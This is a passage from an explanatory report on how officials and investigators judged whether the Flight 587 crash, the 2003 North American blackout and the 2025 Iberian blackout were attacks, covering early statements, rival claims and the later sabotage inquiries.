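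That recording was nevertheless the first good evidence. Blakey had announced that the data recorder had been found, but the device was actually the voice recorder, and investigators listened to it in Washington on the evening of the crash. Black said the next morning that they had heard no unknown voices and nothing unusual apart from the accident itself, according to Dawn's *Airbus crash claimed 269 lives*. The recording captured the pilots discussing turbulence from another aircraft and then struggling for control. A hijacking or a bomb would have sounded different. Investigators still could not explain a rattling noise, De La Cruz (2001) reported in *Rattling heard in cockpit seconds before crash*.

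A week after the crash, the NTSB had a complete transcript, including background noises, with no sign of a bomb. Even then, Blakey said only, "We continue not to have anything that points to" terrorism, according to *Crash looking more like accident* (2001), an Associated Press story reprinted in the Arizona Daily Wildcat, a student newspaper.

The NTSB did not publicly exclude an attack until a hearing on 29 October 2002, almost a year after the crash. CNN's *Investigators Probe Queens Crash of American Airlines Flight 587* (2002) quotes its lead investigator, Bob Benzon, who said his staff had looked for marks of high-speed impacts, gas washing, pitting and explosive residue and found none on any part of the aircraft. He also said the sequence of events was "not consistent with sabotage", which went further than reporting that no evidence of an explosion had been found. The NTSB still did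 not know whether a pilot or a fault had moved the rudder. The lack of blast marks could not settle that question or show whether someone had tampered with the controls.

### Why the tail fin broke

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) settled the question of what caused the crash. Flight 587 had taken off 100 seconds after a Japan Air Lines 747 and twice crossed the turbulent air behind it. The second time, the first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side for almost seven seconds.

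The rudder, the hinged rear part of the tail fin, turns the aircraft's nose left or right. When the nose swings, the aircraft flies partly sideways and the air pushes against the side of the fin. The first officer reversed the rudder again and again, which made each swing bigger than the last. At 9:15:58 the rudder and the sideways airflow were both pushing the fin to the left, and it tore off.

A part's limit load is the greatest force engineers expect it to meet in service, and they must design it to survive one and a half times that. The NTSB calculated that the force bending Flight 587's tail fin reached between 1.83 and 2.14 times the limit load. When Airbus tested a fin to destruction before the model entered service, one of its main attachments broke at about twice the limit load. Flight 587's fin therefore failed at roughly the load the test predicted, and investigators could explain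 the failure without a bomb or hidden defect.

The 747's wake was much too weak to have done this. In a simulation without any pilot inputs, the wake tilted the aircraft by an extra 10 degrees and turned it less than 2.5 degrees sideways to the airflow. To find out what had moved the rudder, the NTSB ran ground tests on another A300-600. Only a pilot pressing the pedals reproduced the pattern on Flight 587's data recorder, while commands from the autopilot or the automatic stabilising system produced a different one.

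Of the 354 witnesses whose accounts the NTSB used, 198 saw fire on the aircraft before it hit the ground. The fin had no fire damage. The NTSB concluded that these witnesses had most likely seen fuel igniting as the engines tore away, or flames from engines whose airflow was disrupted as the aircraft tumbled. Both would have happened after the fin broke off. As with Flight 800, witnesses accurately described a burning aircraft, but the fire they saw was a result of the breakup rather than its cause.

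### Airbus against American Airlines

The Board's probable cause was the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It named two contributing factors, the design of the A300-600's rudder system and parts of American's training programme for recovering from upsets. Airbus put more weight on the training and American on the rudder design, and the two companies had disagreed for some time, according to AIN's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007).

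Airbus argued that American had not taught its pilots how the rudder behaved. In one of the airline's simulator exercises, a 747's wake rolled the aircraft to 90 degrees, far more than a real wake would, which could teach pilots to overreact. Airbus's chief test pilot said that manufacturers had warned airlines in the 1990s against relying on the rudder to recover in such situations. A manager at American replied that these criticisms did not describe what the airline taught.

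The pilots' union at American blamed the rudder, which it said was too sensitive. At 240 knots, it took only about 30 pounds of force to push the pedals as far as they would go. Airbus estimated that the first officer had pressed with up to 140 pounds.

The fleet's history supports the union on this point. Pilots using the rudder had pushed the fins of A300-600s beyond their limit load three times, counting Flight 587, and those of the closely related A310 another three times. The older A300 models had no such events in almost 10 million flight hours, more than either of the newer types had flown. One of the A310 events involved the German airline Interflug, whose pilots had no connection to American's course. But another of the A300-600 events involved American's Flight 903, in May 1997. When inspectors examined that aircraft's fin in March 2002, they found damage at one of its attachments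 that had gone undetected for almost five years.

Carol Carmody, a Board member, objected that her colleagues had played down the training programme. Learmount, in *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*, suspected that outside pressure had influenced even the report's title, which described the fin coming off, whereas the NTSB would normally have described the loss of control. The title is weak evidence of pressure, but the companies were fighting over lawsuits and reputations, and nobody in that dispute was arguing that a bomb had caused the crash.

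### The shoe-bomb claim

Mohammed Jabarah, a captured al-Qaeda member, agreed in 2002 to cooperate with American investigators. He said a lieutenant of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, had told him that al-Qaeda had recruited two men to blow up airliners with shoe bombs. One was Richard Reid, whom passengers and crew overpowered on a flight over the Atlantic on 22 December 2001. The other was Abderraouf Jdey, a Canadian citizen who, according to the lieutenant, had destroyed Flight 587.

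According to a Canadian government memorandum that recorded the claim, Jdey was to have used his Canadian passport. American Airlines' passenger list showed nobody travelling on a Canadian passport. Ted Lopatkiewicz, the NTSB's spokesman, responded that investigators had found no evidence of a terrorist on board or of anything happening in the cabin. He said the aircraft had crashed because its fin came off.

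The recorders are stronger evidence against a bomb than the passenger list, since a bomber could have used a false name. The voice recorder picked up a loud bang, but only when the fin broke, after nearly seven seconds of rudder movements. A shoe bomb exploding at that moment could not have caused the earlier pedal movements. The lieutenant may have believed what he said, or he may have been claiming credit for a disaster that was already in the news.

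### Judgement or luck?

Leaving the NTSB in charge was sound judgement. The law required it unless the Attorney General intervened. The FBI was already at the scene and could have taken the lead that evening if the voice recorder had captured an explosion.

Officials who leaned towards an accident were right partly by luck, because some of their reasons turned out to be wrong. George Pataki, the governor of New York, said in CNN's *Rudolph Giuliani News Conference* (2001) that the pilot was believed to have dumped fuel over the bay, which suggested that he knew of a mechanical failure. The pilots said nothing about dumping fuel in the seconds before the crash, and the fuel probably escaped when the engines came off. The next day investigators were concentrating on an engine that might have blown apart, according to CNN's *Mayor Rudy Giuliani Speaks about the Crash of Flight 587* (2001), but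 both engines had been working normally.

The government also wanted people to stay calm. Airlines were losing billions of dollars, Thanksgiving was ten days away, and Fleischer used the same briefing to repeat that Americans should keep flying. This motive is a reason to distrust the anonymous reassurances, but it does not explain the White House's own statement, which was among the most cautious of the day. Giuliani described his approach as "presume the worse, and hope for the best", and closing the bridges while declining to guess at the cause was a sensible way to follow it.

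The greatest piece of luck was that the aircraft fell on land. Searchers found the voice recorder at the main crash site in Queens within about four hours, and they found the data recorder the next day. The recorders from EgyptAir Flight 990 had spent more than a week on the seabed. Flight 587 was turning towards a navigation point over the Atlantic, 30 miles south-east of Kennedy. If the fin had broken a few minutes later, the wreckage would have been under water, and the FBI would have had scores of people describing a burning aircraft and no recordings. It was in almost exactly that position after TWA Flight 800 crashed in July 1996.

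## What did officials say in the first hours of the 2003 blackout?

When the power failed across the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003, nobody had a clear right to lead the investigation. The NTSB has default priority in transport investigations, but no American agency had a similar claim over a blackout. For the first day, politicians and their press offices gave their own explanations, often based on little more than what a power company had told them. They were right that terrorists had not caused the blackout, but almost every place and mechanism they named was wrong.

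### "No evidence at this moment"

New York City went dark at 4:11 p.m., according to PBS. In CNN's *Niagara Mohawk Power Grid Overloaded May Be Outage Cause* (2003), a broadcast that began at 4:37, a correspondent reported that the Department of Homeland Security did not yet know whether the blackout was an attack. Minutes later, the anchor relayed an unnamed New York state official's statement that the grid of Niagara Mohawk, an upstate utility, had overloaded, and that this was most likely a natural occurrence and not terrorism.

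| Time (Eastern) | Who spoke | On terrorism | On the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after 4:37 p.m. | A Homeland Security official | Did not know | Did not know |
| Before 4:53 | A New York state official | Not terrorism | An overloaded grid at Niagara Mohawk |
| 4:53 | Michael Bloomberg, mayor of New York | No evidence so far | Probably something natural near Niagara Falls, starting "up in Canada" |
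| Soon after 5:00 | A White House official | "Absolutely no evidence" | Did not know |
| Soon after 5:00 | The FBI | No warnings beforehand | Technical or otherwise, still checking |
| By 7:36 | The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body | Did not appear to be an attack | Did not know |
| After 8:46 | President Bush | Certain it was not a terrorist act | A report of lightning near Niagara, still under investigation |
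| 9:11 the next morning | Homeland Security, through CNN | Probably not, but still looking for foul play | Did not know |

Bloomberg gave the fullest reasons. Asked in CNN's *Interview With Michael Bloomberg* (2003) whether he could be 100 per cent sure that this was not terrorism, he replied that he was 100 per cent sure there was "no evidence at this moment". He had spoken to the chairman of Con Edison, the city's electricity company, and to the fire and police commissioners. He said there were no major fires and that Con Edison's equipment had shut itself down as designed, without damage. The shutdown, he said, also explained the black smoke over 14th Street that some people had taken for a fire.

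These were good reasons to believe that nobody had attacked New York City. But the failure had reached the city from outside, so an undamaged power station in Manhattan was little evidence of how it began. Bloomberg seems to have understood this, because he added that he would have to rely on information from the power companies upstate.

Officials in Washington gave weaker reasons for doubting an attack. One told CNN that a suspected attack would have led to a series of urgent meetings, and that there was no sign of any. This reasoning is nearly circular, because officials would call such meetings only if they already suspected an attack. The FBI's point about warnings was better, but officials had relied on the same weak evidence after Flight 587. PBS (2003) reported that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate power trade, also saw no indication of terrorism.

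Officials' caveats were lost almost immediately in news coverage. In CNN's *No Evidence Yet Outage is Terror Related* (2003), the anchor cited a written statement from Homeland Security as evidence that the blackout was not terrorism. In the statement, the department said only that it was working to determine the cause. Later in the broadcast, the correspondent who had read it out corrected "the impression that the federal government is ruling that out".

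Later that day, the department said that initial reports pointed to a power system failure and not to terrorism, according to CNN (2003). Bush had not yet spoken at 8:46 p.m., according to CNN's *Skeptecism About The Veracity of Mayor Bloomberg's Prediction* (2003). When he spoke in San Diego, he went further than the department and ruled out terrorism, but he left open whether lightning was the cause (*Remarks on the Power Blackout in Portions of North America*, 2003).

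By the next morning, reporters were describing the first denial as a quick success. CNN's *NYC Mayor Calls for Patience, Understanding* (2003) noted that officials had taken only 45 minutes to say that terrorism was probably not the cause, and that Homeland Security was still looking for foul play. The department was right to keep looking, because officials could not have searched much in 45 minutes.

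The story about an overload at Niagara Mohawk spread in a similar way. When the anchor asked Mayor Bloomberg to confirm it, he said he had heard the same thing but that someone would have to ask the company. Within minutes CNN was reporting the overload as the cause and citing the mayor. Viewers would have thought that two officials had confirmed it independently, but Bloomberg had only heard the rumour. That night Niagara Mohawk's own officials were still stumped, according to Electricity Forum's *Origin of Blackout Remains A Mystery*.

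### Each country blames the other

Bloomberg's remark about Canada was confused, since the company he named in the next sentence is in New York State. But the office of New York's governor, George Pataki, also suspected a transmission problem from Canada. Canadian officials responded with accusations of their own and gave at least three explanations over the evening.

| Claim | Who made it | Source they gave | What happened to it |
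|---|---|---|---|
| The blackout started in Canada | Bloomberg | None | Both governments announced a joint inquiry the next day |
| A transmission problem from Canada | Pataki's spokeswoman | None | The same |
| Lightning hit a power plant on the American side of Niagara | Jim Munson, spokesman for Prime Minister Jean Chrétien | "We have been informed" | The plant's owner denied it, and Chrétien's office switched to a fire the same evening |
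| A fire at the Niagara plant | Chrétien's office | None | The plant was running normally |
| A fire at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania | John McCallum, the defence minister | Unspecified American sources | McCallum changed it to an "outage" within minutes |
| An outage at a power plant in the north-eastern United States | McCallum's spokesman | Various sources, some of them American | McCallum declined to discuss the cause the next day |

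Canadian officials first blamed lightning. An early report, the Associated Press' *Canada Blames Power Outage on Lightning* (2003), gave no other Canadian explanation and already included a denial from the New York Power Authority, which owns the Niagara plant. According to CBS News' *U.S., Canada Play Blame Game*, a manager there said a strike strong enough to break equipment would have shown up in the control room. A reporter outside could see that the lights were on. The National Weather Service put the day's closest lightning near Chicago, more than 400 miles away.

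McCallum's version was more alarming because it involved a nuclear plant. "The fire started at a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania," he told reporters in Ottawa, according to the Associated Press (Cohen, 2003). A spokeswoman for Pennsylvania's emergency agency called this "bizarre". McCallum could have checked the claim by calling the agency, which had a direct line to each of the state's five nuclear plants. All five were running at full power.

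Ring (2003), also of the Associated Press, reported that Chrétien's office in Ottawa had no emergency generator and that his aides wrote their first statement by hand, by candlelight. The national emergency office's press lines had failed. McCallum blamed the general confusion for his mistakes, which excuses him for not knowing the cause, but he still should not have named one.

The American claims lasted longer. Ring recorded McCallum's retreat but no retraction by Bloomberg or Pataki, and newspapers on the morning of 15 August still gave the Canadian transmission problem as the most likely cause. The claim of "a possible transmission problem" was hard to disprove because it was so vague. Pennsylvania could check five nuclear plants in minutes, but nobody could check Ontario's whole grid that quickly.

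On Friday, Bush and Chrétien officially ended the quarrel. They spoke by telephone for ten minutes and announced a joint task force led by the American energy secretary and the Canadian natural resources minister. McCallum told reporters the same day that the cause was "not a question for today" and that a detailed analysis would follow once the power was back.

The companies and agencies were right about their own equipment. The New York Power Authority had not had a lightning strike, Pennsylvania had not had a nuclear fire, and the trouble had not started on the Ontario power company's system, as its spokesman said. The mistake was to infer that it had therefore started in a neighboring area. The investigation later traced it to Ohio, which none of them had mentioned. The Canadians were right that it started in the United States, but wrong about the state, the power plant and what had happened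 there.

### Why nobody could know

The blackout covered parts of eight states and Ontario, where many separate companies and regional operators ran the grid. Each could monitor its own lines and power stations in detail, but none could monitor the whole network.

A grid operator can measure a surge as it crosses the boundary of its system without knowing where it began, because the neighbouring system may only be passing it on. That may be why officials in New York and Canada each suspected that the problem had started on the other's side.

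The failure also spread too fast for anyone to follow. Lines in Ohio had started to fail about an hour before New York lost power, but most of the spread took about seven minutes. To find the origin, engineers had to collect records from all the operators and put thousands of events in order, some of them only fractions of a second apart.

NERC had a broader view than any one company, but its first announcement was the most cautious of the day. Donelan (2003) forwarded it to a mailing list of network engineers in *August 14 2003 Power Outages*, reporting that the council did not know for sure whether the various blackouts were related.

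CNN (2003) reported that by Friday evening outside experts had stopped speculating and said it would take days to find the cause. About 42 hours after the failure, neither NERC nor the federal regulator had determined the cause, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Blackout and the Question of Homeland Security* (2003). Four weeks later, the U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003) listed the main failures from about noon onwards. The task force deliberately left out how one event had led to the next, because it was still working that out.

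### Why the denials held up better

On 14 August, officials ruled out an attack and offered explanations for the blackout before they knew enough to do either. They were right that it was not an attack but wrong about the cause, partly because an accident was always the best guess, as New York's earlier great blackouts, in 1965 and 1977, had both been accidents.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials had put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent and could think of 20 equally likely places for an accident to begin. "It was not an attack" would then have had a 95 per cent chance of being right, while a claim that the blackout began in any particular place would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Naming a mechanism as well would have lowered the odds further. Bush's claim was therefore much more likely to be true than McCallum's, even if Bush had no better information about terrorism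 than McCallum had about Pennsylvania.

The record of the denials is therefore weak evidence of how well officials had investigated. If saboteurs had damaged a line in Ohio, the mayor of New York would have seen the same undamaged power stations and said the same things. "No evidence so far" would still have been honest, but Bush's certainty would have been a serious mistake.

### A worm and a claim of responsibility

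Some officials suspected a computer worm called Blaster, which had appeared three days before the blackout and exploited a flaw in nearly every version of Microsoft Windows. By 5 p.m., they were asking security experts whether it could have played a part. Some experts said no, while others thought it might have had some indirect effect.

It was reasonable to ask whether the worm had caused the blackout. Someone had released it on purpose, but it spread to whatever vulnerable computers it could find. If it had disabled a utility's computers, the blackout would have resulted from a crime but not from an attack on the grid. That finding would have been awkward for everyone who had spoken about terrorism, because it fit neither part of "terrorism or natural occurrence." The task force later examined the worm along with the other suspicions of sabotage.

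Within days, a group calling itself the Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigades claimed responsibility for the blackout in the name of al-Qaeda. In a communiqué, the group said it had hit two main power plants supplying the eastern United States, as a present to the Iraqi people. It would not explain how, saying it expected to use the same method again.

The group's claim is weak evidence even without a technical investigation. An attacker could have proved it by naming one of the plants, but the group offered only a detail that anyone could have taken from the news, since Canadian officials had spent Thursday evening blaming a power plant at Niagara and another in Pennsylvania. The faxes from Cairo after Flight 800 had the same weakness.

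By 25 August the group had also claimed the bombing of the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad, according to UPI's *Al-Qaida says it did Baghdad U.N. bombing* (2003). It later claimed a series of hotel bombings in Istanbul, as did a Kurdish group, and Turkish investigators ignored the Brigades, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Abu Hafs Al-masri Brigades* (2005). When the Brigades claimed the London bombings, Fox News reported that terrorism experts considered most of the group's claims unsubstantiated and some plainly fake, and were not sure the group was much more than a name.

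### Spain and Portugal in 2025

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33 p.m., the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, in some places for up to ten hours. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, was more careful than most officials had been in 2003. In his first statement, which his office, La Moncloa, published in *Pedro Sánchez* (2025), he said that he had no conclusive information, ruled nothing out and asked people not to speculate. That evening he said that the system had lost 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, about 60 per cent of demand, and that specialists did not yet know why.

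By mid-afternoon, Juan Manuel Moreno, the president of Andalusia, was saying that everything pointed to a cyberattack and that nothing else could explain a blackout of this size, according to The Olive Press' *'A blackout of this magnitude can only be caused by a cyberattack'* (2025). He said he had consulted cybersecurity experts, as the security blog Reversemode (2025) noted. But a blackout's size is a poor guide to whether someone caused it deliberately, since the 2003 blackout affected a similar number of people and began with untrimmed trees.

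Other leaders leaned against a cyberattack. António Costa, president of the European Council, saw no indications of one, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), and Luís Montenegro, Portugal's prime minister, used almost the same words. According to the subheading of The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez urges "no speculation" about the blackout* (2025), Teresa Ribera, a senior vice-president of the European Commission, "rules out" a cyberattack. In Reversemode's milder account, her position was that there was currently no evidence of foul play.

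Neighbours blamed each other again, though less wildly. According to Offshore Technology, Portugal placed the origin in Spain, while Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, pointed to the loss of its connection with France. The collapse did begin in Spain, and the loss of the French connection was part of it rather than its origin.

The next day Red Eléctrica ruled out a cyberattack. Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack* (2025) called this definitive, but Clark and Weise (2025), in *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*, reported that the company had described its conclusions as preliminary. The company was also speaking about its own control centre, and an attacker could have targeted power stations instead. Sánchez did not adopt the finding and said the government had to do its own analysis. This was sensible, because Red Eléctrica had a stake in the outcome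 of the inquiry.

Spain divided the work early and gave different bodies different questions:

| Who investigated | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A judge of the National High Court, with the police and cybersecurity agencies | Was it terrorist sabotage? | Case closed on 12 January 2026 |
| A government committee, with separate groups for cybersecurity and for the grid | What happened, and how can Spain prevent a repeat? | Report on 17 June 2025 |
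| A European panel of 49 experts | What were the root causes? | Facts on 3 October 2025, final report on 20 March 2026 |
| Spain's energy and competition regulator | Did companies break the rules? | Cases still under way in December 2026 |

Judge José Luis Calama of Spain's High Court, the Audiencia Nacional, opened the criminal case on 29 April. His order cited no evidence of an attack (Audiencia Nacional, 2025). He reasoned that the cause was unknown, that cyberterrorism was one possibility, and that hackers had already blacked out part of Ukraine. He gave the police, Red Eléctrica and the national cryptology centre ten days to send him preliminary reports.

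That is a very low threshold for a terrorism investigation, but opening one did not give the judge control of the technical inquiry. Much of the evidence was computer logs, recordings and measurements, which investigators can copy, so engineers did not have to wait for detectives to finish with it, as engineers at Calverton had.

The government's committee took 49 days to investigate. More than 75 people in six teams looked for intruders at Red Eléctrica, in regional control centres and at generating plants. They found security weaknesses but no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the blackout, according to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025). The committee traced the collapse to a surge in voltage. Too little equipment was controlling the voltage, the measures that reduced earlier oscillations had pushed it up, and power plants then disconnected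 one after another, some improperly.

Sara Aagesen, the minister in charge, said that some of the data the committee wanted were incomplete or contradictory and that some never arrived. The committee also left out company names, partly to protect legal proceedings, so readers of its report could learn how the grid had failed but not whose power plants had disconnected when they should have stayed on.

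The European panel was better placed to criticise Red Eléctrica. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set it up two weeks after the failure. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel, although engineers from the Spanish and Portuguese operators were also members (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*). ENTSO-E's president summed up the final report by saying "There is no single cause" (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026, *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say*). An official who had named one mechanism on the first day would therefore have been only partly right at best.

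Sánchez had been less cautious about mechanisms than about attackers, although denying a particular mechanism on the second day was almost as risky as asserting one. In a second statement, on 29 April, he warned against haste but also said that there had been no problem of excess renewables (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez*, 2025). He said that people who blamed a lack of nuclear power were lying or showing their ignorance. The European panel did not blame an excess of renewables, but it found that many of the generators that disconnected were of a type common in wind and solar plants and had operated too rigidly to cope with the rising voltage.

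Calama closed the criminal case after more than eight months. According to El Cronista, police had found no mention of an intrusion in 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica, and cybersecurity officials had visited control centres. The judge found not even a minimal indication of terrorist sabotage and left any dispute between the companies to the civil and administrative authorities. El Cronista described the closure as definitive, but Ara's *The National Court has closed the investigation into the general blackout* called it provisional, which would allow the court to reopen the case if new evidence appeared. A machine translation of Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026) dropped a "no" from the subheading, making it appear that the judge had ruled the blackout was computer terrorism.

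The question of fault remained open for longer. In October 2026 the regulator reprimanded Red Eléctrica for poor coordination and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process of restoring power, according to González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that by 3 December the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, and was preparing to notify the companies. The regulator had classed only three cases as very serious, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and Iberdrola, one of Spain's largest electricity companies.

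## How did the US–Canada task force check for sabotage?

On 15 August 2003, Bush and Chrétien asked their joint task force to find out why the power had failed and how to prevent another blackout. Sabotage was a possible cause, so the task force looked for it alongside equipment faults and human error. It could start work before anyone had decided whether the blackout was a crime.

### One task force, three groups

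Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary, and Herb Dhaliwal, Canada's minister of natural resources, chaired the task force. The other members were Tom Ridge, by then secretary of homeland security, Canada's deputy prime minister, and the heads of four energy and nuclear regulators. On 27 August the chairs announced three working groups, one each for the electric system, the nuclear plants and security. Each group had co-chairs from both countries, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

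Robert Liscouski of the Department of Homeland Security and William Elliott of the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's cabinet, led the security group. Its members included two FBI section chiefs, one of them responsible for computer intrusions, and officials from Canada's security intelligence service, its electronic intelligence agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Ontario and the eight affected states also sent officials. The group split into six teams:

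| Team | Who led it | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber analysis | The CERT Coordination Center, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the RCMP | Malicious use of the companies' networks, including by worms |
| Intelligence | Homeland Security and the RCMP | Plots, threats and claims of responsibility |
| Physical security | The Secret Service and the RCMP | Break-ins or disloyal staff at control rooms and computer rooms |
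| Policies and procedures | Homeland Security and Canada's public safety department | Weaknesses in how companies maintained and updated control systems |
| Supporting infrastructure | Homeland Security and Canada's public safety department | Failures of cooling, backup power or telecommunications |
| Root cause liaison | Not named | Signs of malice behind the causes the engineers found |

Whenever the engineers identified a possible cause, the liaison team worked with them to assess whether someone could have brought it about deliberately. In the Flight 800 investigation, by contrast, agents and engineers mostly examined the same wreckage separately and argued about what each could see.

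The task force also pooled the engineering evidence. Companies sent each record once, either to the Department of Energy or to NERC, the industry's standards body. NERC kept more than 10,000 files at its headquarters in Princeton, where the teams of analysts could use them. The files included transcripts of all the taped telephone calls between the control centres involved.

Members of the groups and teams signed agreements to keep company data confidential and not to make independent or premature statements. This was sensible after the first evening, when officials in each country had blamed power plants in the other. It also meant outsiders had to wait three months for the evidence.

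Two American laws from 1974 let the energy secretary inspect company premises and copy records, but in Canada the task force was only an advisory body and could not compel anyone to give evidence. Many power plant owners offered little information about why their generators had shut down, and the engineers warned that they might never fully explain all the shutdowns.

### How the blackout began

The engineers traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy supplied Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was supposed to watch for problems across a wider region that included FirstEnergy's grid.

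| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 p.m. | MISO's software for modelling the state of the grid gives a bad result. An engineer corrects it but forgets to turn its automatic runs back on, and goes to lunch |
| 1:31 | A generating unit on Lake Erie shuts down, so FirstEnergy has to import more power |
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, and its operators do not notice |
| 3:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and shuts down |
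| 3:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line does the same |
| 3:41 | The Star–South Canton line shuts down after repeated contact with a tree |
| From 3:39 | Smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland overload and begin to fail |
| 4:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the failure begins to spread out of control |
| 4:06 to 4:12 | Most of the blackout's more than 800 recorded events take place |

FirstEnergy lost three major power lines in 36 minutes because it had let trees grow into the space that was supposed to stay clear beneath them. When a line shuts down, the electricity it was carrying moves at once to other lines, which heat up, stretch and sag. A series of accidents could therefore look like a coordinated attack. The engineers found, however, that FirstEnergy's lines had not sagged unusually far. The first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load, the second 88 per cent, and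 the third 93 per cent of its emergency rating.

Investigators had good evidence that the lines had touched trees. Electrical records from the first line had the pattern typical of a short circuit through a tree, and investigators used them to work out where to look. There they found the remains of a tree with burn marks more than 35 feet up. A tree-trimming crew saw the second line touch a tree. Investigators also checked whether the burns could be old, and found no record of trees causing a sustained outage on any of the three lines since the start of 2001.

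Protective equipment disconnected the Sammis–Star line even though the line had not hit a tree. The equipment had measured a very high current and a low voltage, which also occur in a short circuit. Power then surged onto other lines, and the same kind of automatic protection helped spread the failure across Ohio and Michigan.

FirstEnergy's operators could have prevented the wider blackout by deliberately cutting off some customers. The engineers calculated that dropping 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 would have been enough, about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. But the operators did not know they had an emergency. When a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 2:32 to ask about a line that had briefly shut down, FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue the matter. At 3:41 the lights flickered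 in FirstEnergy's control centre as it switched to emergency power. A minute later an operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

### A software fault or an intruder?

The alarm failure was the most suspicious event of the afternoon, because an attacker might well start by disabling the grid's alarms. FirstEnergy's alarms stopped 51 minutes before it lost the first major line. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer had disabled monitoring computers at Davis-Besse, a FirstEnergy nuclear plant that was shut down at the time.

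FirstEnergy's own analysis suggested that the alarm program had stalled while processing a single event. New data piled up behind it and overflowed the program's memory. Some terminals at remote sites then stopped working, and at 2:41 the main computer running the program failed. A backup took over automatically, but the program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed within three seconds, took up to 59 seconds to do so.

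Computer staff received automatic alerts about the failed machines but did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main computer at 3:08 and checked that its programs were running. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the control room whether alarms were coming in.

All the later computer failures could have followed from the first, so an intruder would only have had to stall the program at 2:14. The program had failed before, but FirstEnergy's staff had never seen it fail in this way. Its supplier, General Electric, later told other customers how to deal with the fault. These facts make an accident plausible, but they do not rule out an attack, because an intruder could have exploited the fault.

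The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data and sending them to MISO and American Electric Power, whose staff called FirstEnergy about what they saw. This is better evidence against sabotage, because an attacker trying to hide failing power lines would have had a strong reason to stop those data too.

The trees are even stronger evidence against sabotage. Someone who had taken over the control system could have switched lines off directly, but these lines short-circuited through trees that had been growing for years, which an intruder could not have arranged by computer. The timing of the alarm failure is also less remarkable than it looks. Earlier alarm failures had not led to a blackout, and this one mattered because the trees touched the lines that same afternoon.

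Investigators also considered the Blaster worm. Analysts working for Homeland Security compared its spread with the course of the outage, and the security group concluded that worms had not significantly affected the power companies. The group defined a "malicious cyber event" as tampering meant to disrupt the power system, so a worm that spread at random might not have counted as one.

Repairing the alarms may have destroyed evidence. FirstEnergy and General Electric decided late that day that only a complete restart of the control system would fix them, and the alarms were working again that night. A restart normally clears a computer's memory, where an intruder may leave traces. FirstEnergy's operators needed alarms during the blackout, but a detective would have wanted a copy of the memory first. A chemist and a metallurgist had the same conflict over a piece of fuel tank, but here the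 company made the decision before any investigator arrived.

### What the security group left out

The security group decided not to analyse logs from the companies' firewalls, routers and intrusion detection systems, or records of changes to their software, because it thought the interviews, telephone transcripts, intelligence and engineers' documents were enough. This is the weakest part of its work, because those logs were an obvious place to look for an intruder. The group also did not analyse the control system logs that NERC had collected from the companies in August, which the engineers wanted for reconstructing the sequence of failures.

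It also surveyed only seven organisations: FirstEnergy, American Electric Power, MISO, General Electric's power systems division, another utility and two other bodies that coordinated the grid. It chose them because the engineers had placed the start of the blackout near them, and it said its findings applied only to those seven. This was a reasonable way to limit the work, but it meant the search for an attacker depended on the engineers being right about where the blackout started.

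The group was responsible for computers and the buildings that housed them, but not for power lines and pylons. It offered to investigate break-ins elsewhere but heard of none. The people who inspected the lines on the ground were therefore mainly the engineers' tree specialists. When they visited the site of the second contact between a line and a tree in October, little of the tree was left except a stump. At the first site, someone had already removed parts of the tree. The specialists had photographs and a witness for the second contact, so the loss of that tree did little harm. If police had suspected that someone had cut the trees down onto the lines, they would have wanted both sites sealed on the first night.

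The intelligence team had a general warning to work with. In late July, both governments had told the energy industry that al-Qaeda might try to blow up oil facilities, power plants or nuclear plants on the American east coast that summer, although the FBI told reporters on the day of the blackout that it had received no warnings. Investigators found no sign of an explosion. On 4 September Larry Mefford, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told Congress that the Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigades' claim to have caused the blackout appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking".

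### What the two reports found

The task force published its interim report on 19 November 2003, after its members voted unanimously to accept it. In *Remarks by Secretary of Energy Spencer Abraham*, Abraham (2003) announced that the security group had found "no evidence to date" of terrorism, foul play or sabotage. This finding was provisional, and the group went on to hold more interviews, though it collected no new data.

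In the final report, released on 5 April 2004, the group again found no evidence that malicious people had caused or contributed to the blackout. It went further and said its data were good enough "to exclude the probability" of a malicious cyber event as a direct or significant cause, but elsewhere in the same chapter it accepted that such an attack "cannot be ruled out entirely".

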